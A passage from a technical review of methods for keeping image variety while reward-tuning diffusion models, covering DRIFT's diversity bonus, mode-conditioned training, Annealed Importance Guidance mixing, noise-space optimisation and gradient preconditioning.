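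DRIFT's bonus changes which policy is best, although Liu and colleagues claim that it doesn't. They cite a result about rewards based on the change in a quantity from one step to the next, but that result requires the quantity to be zero at the end of an episode. In DRIFT, the final quantity is the diversity of the finished image, and the bonuses add up to that diversity. If one image has a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1, and another has 0.8 and 0.5, adding reward and diversity with equal weight makes the second image better. Because the bonus changes the optimum, it can preserve variety even in the best policy.

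### Labelling the kind of output

Mode-conditioned training labels each training example with its kind as well as its score. The developer first sorts the examples into kinds, by hand or by clustering, and then trains the model with both labels. At generation time, the program chooses a kind, for example with equal probability for each, and conditions the model on that kind and a high score.

This changes the balance between kinds without asking the model to favour unusual outputs. In the earlier example, river metaphors outnumber thief metaphors ten to one among those with the top mark, so ten ordinary samples have a 39% chance of all being about rivers. A program that requests each kind five times always gets both if the model follows the labels. Reinforcement learning can use the same labels by comparing each output only with others of its kind, so that a kind with a slightly lower average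 reward doesn't disappear.

The method needs a list of the kinds of output that matter to the user, and it can't protect a kind nobody has labelled. Extra labels also leave fewer examples for each combination of kind and score, which brings back the sparse-data problem. A fair test would report the score for each kind as well as the number of kinds, because equal sampling could hide that some kinds score much worse.

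### Mixing the original and tuned models

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, restore variety after training. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, combines the estimates of the original and tuned models at each denoising step:

$$\hat v(x_t) = \gamma(t)\,v_{\text{original}}(x_t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,v_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)$$

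The weight γ(t) falls from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. The original model therefore determines the composition while the image is mostly noise, and the tuned model improves the details. This fits the DiverseGRPO finding that most diversity depends on the early steps.

The user can change the schedule without retraining. By contrast, Jena and colleagues had to train a separate model for every KL weight. Each model took 32 GPU-hours, for a total of 256 GPU-hours across the eight weights they tried. The best weight also differed between models. With PickScore as the reward, it was about 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10 for the larger SDXL.

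In plots of reward against diversity, mixing gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty or scaling down the weight changes made in tuning. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred the images from mixing for both diversity and quality. But that study compared mixing only with a model tuned without any restraint, so it doesn't show that people would prefer mixing to a well-chosen KL penalty.

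Mixing should work best when the score depends on details such as texture or colour. If it depends on the number of objects or whether a scene is harmful, the original model may determine those features before the tuned model has much influence. Safety scores should therefore be checked separately for each schedule.

### Reports of little or no loss

Some 2026 reports describe higher rewards with almost no loss of variety. In one, learned noise optimisation kept 99.2% of the original diversity, measured by LPIPS (the perceptual distance between images). This method leaves the image generator unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to better images. The report's measurements covered only within-prompt variety and image quality, so they don't show whether images for different prompts became more alike in style or subject.

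Choosing the noise doesn't prevent collapse by itself. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives the target for a generator g that turns noise z into an output:

$$q^*(z) \propto q(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(g(z))}{\lambda}\right)$$

Passing this noise through the generator gives exactly the exponential tilt of its outputs, because all noise that leads to the same output is weighted by the same factor. If the penalty is weak enough, the target is as narrow as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Diversity can stay nearly complete because the tilt was mild or because the scorer accepts many kinds of image, so interpreting the diversity figure also requires knowing the gain in reward.

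Another 2026 report found little or no loss of variety with gradient preconditioning, which rescales each weight update before applying it. Preconditioning changes the route to the optimum but not the optimum itself, so it would not affect variety if training got that far. It can help where training adds to the collapse, or where the developer stops early. Testing a model trained this way after much longer training would show whether the variety lasts.
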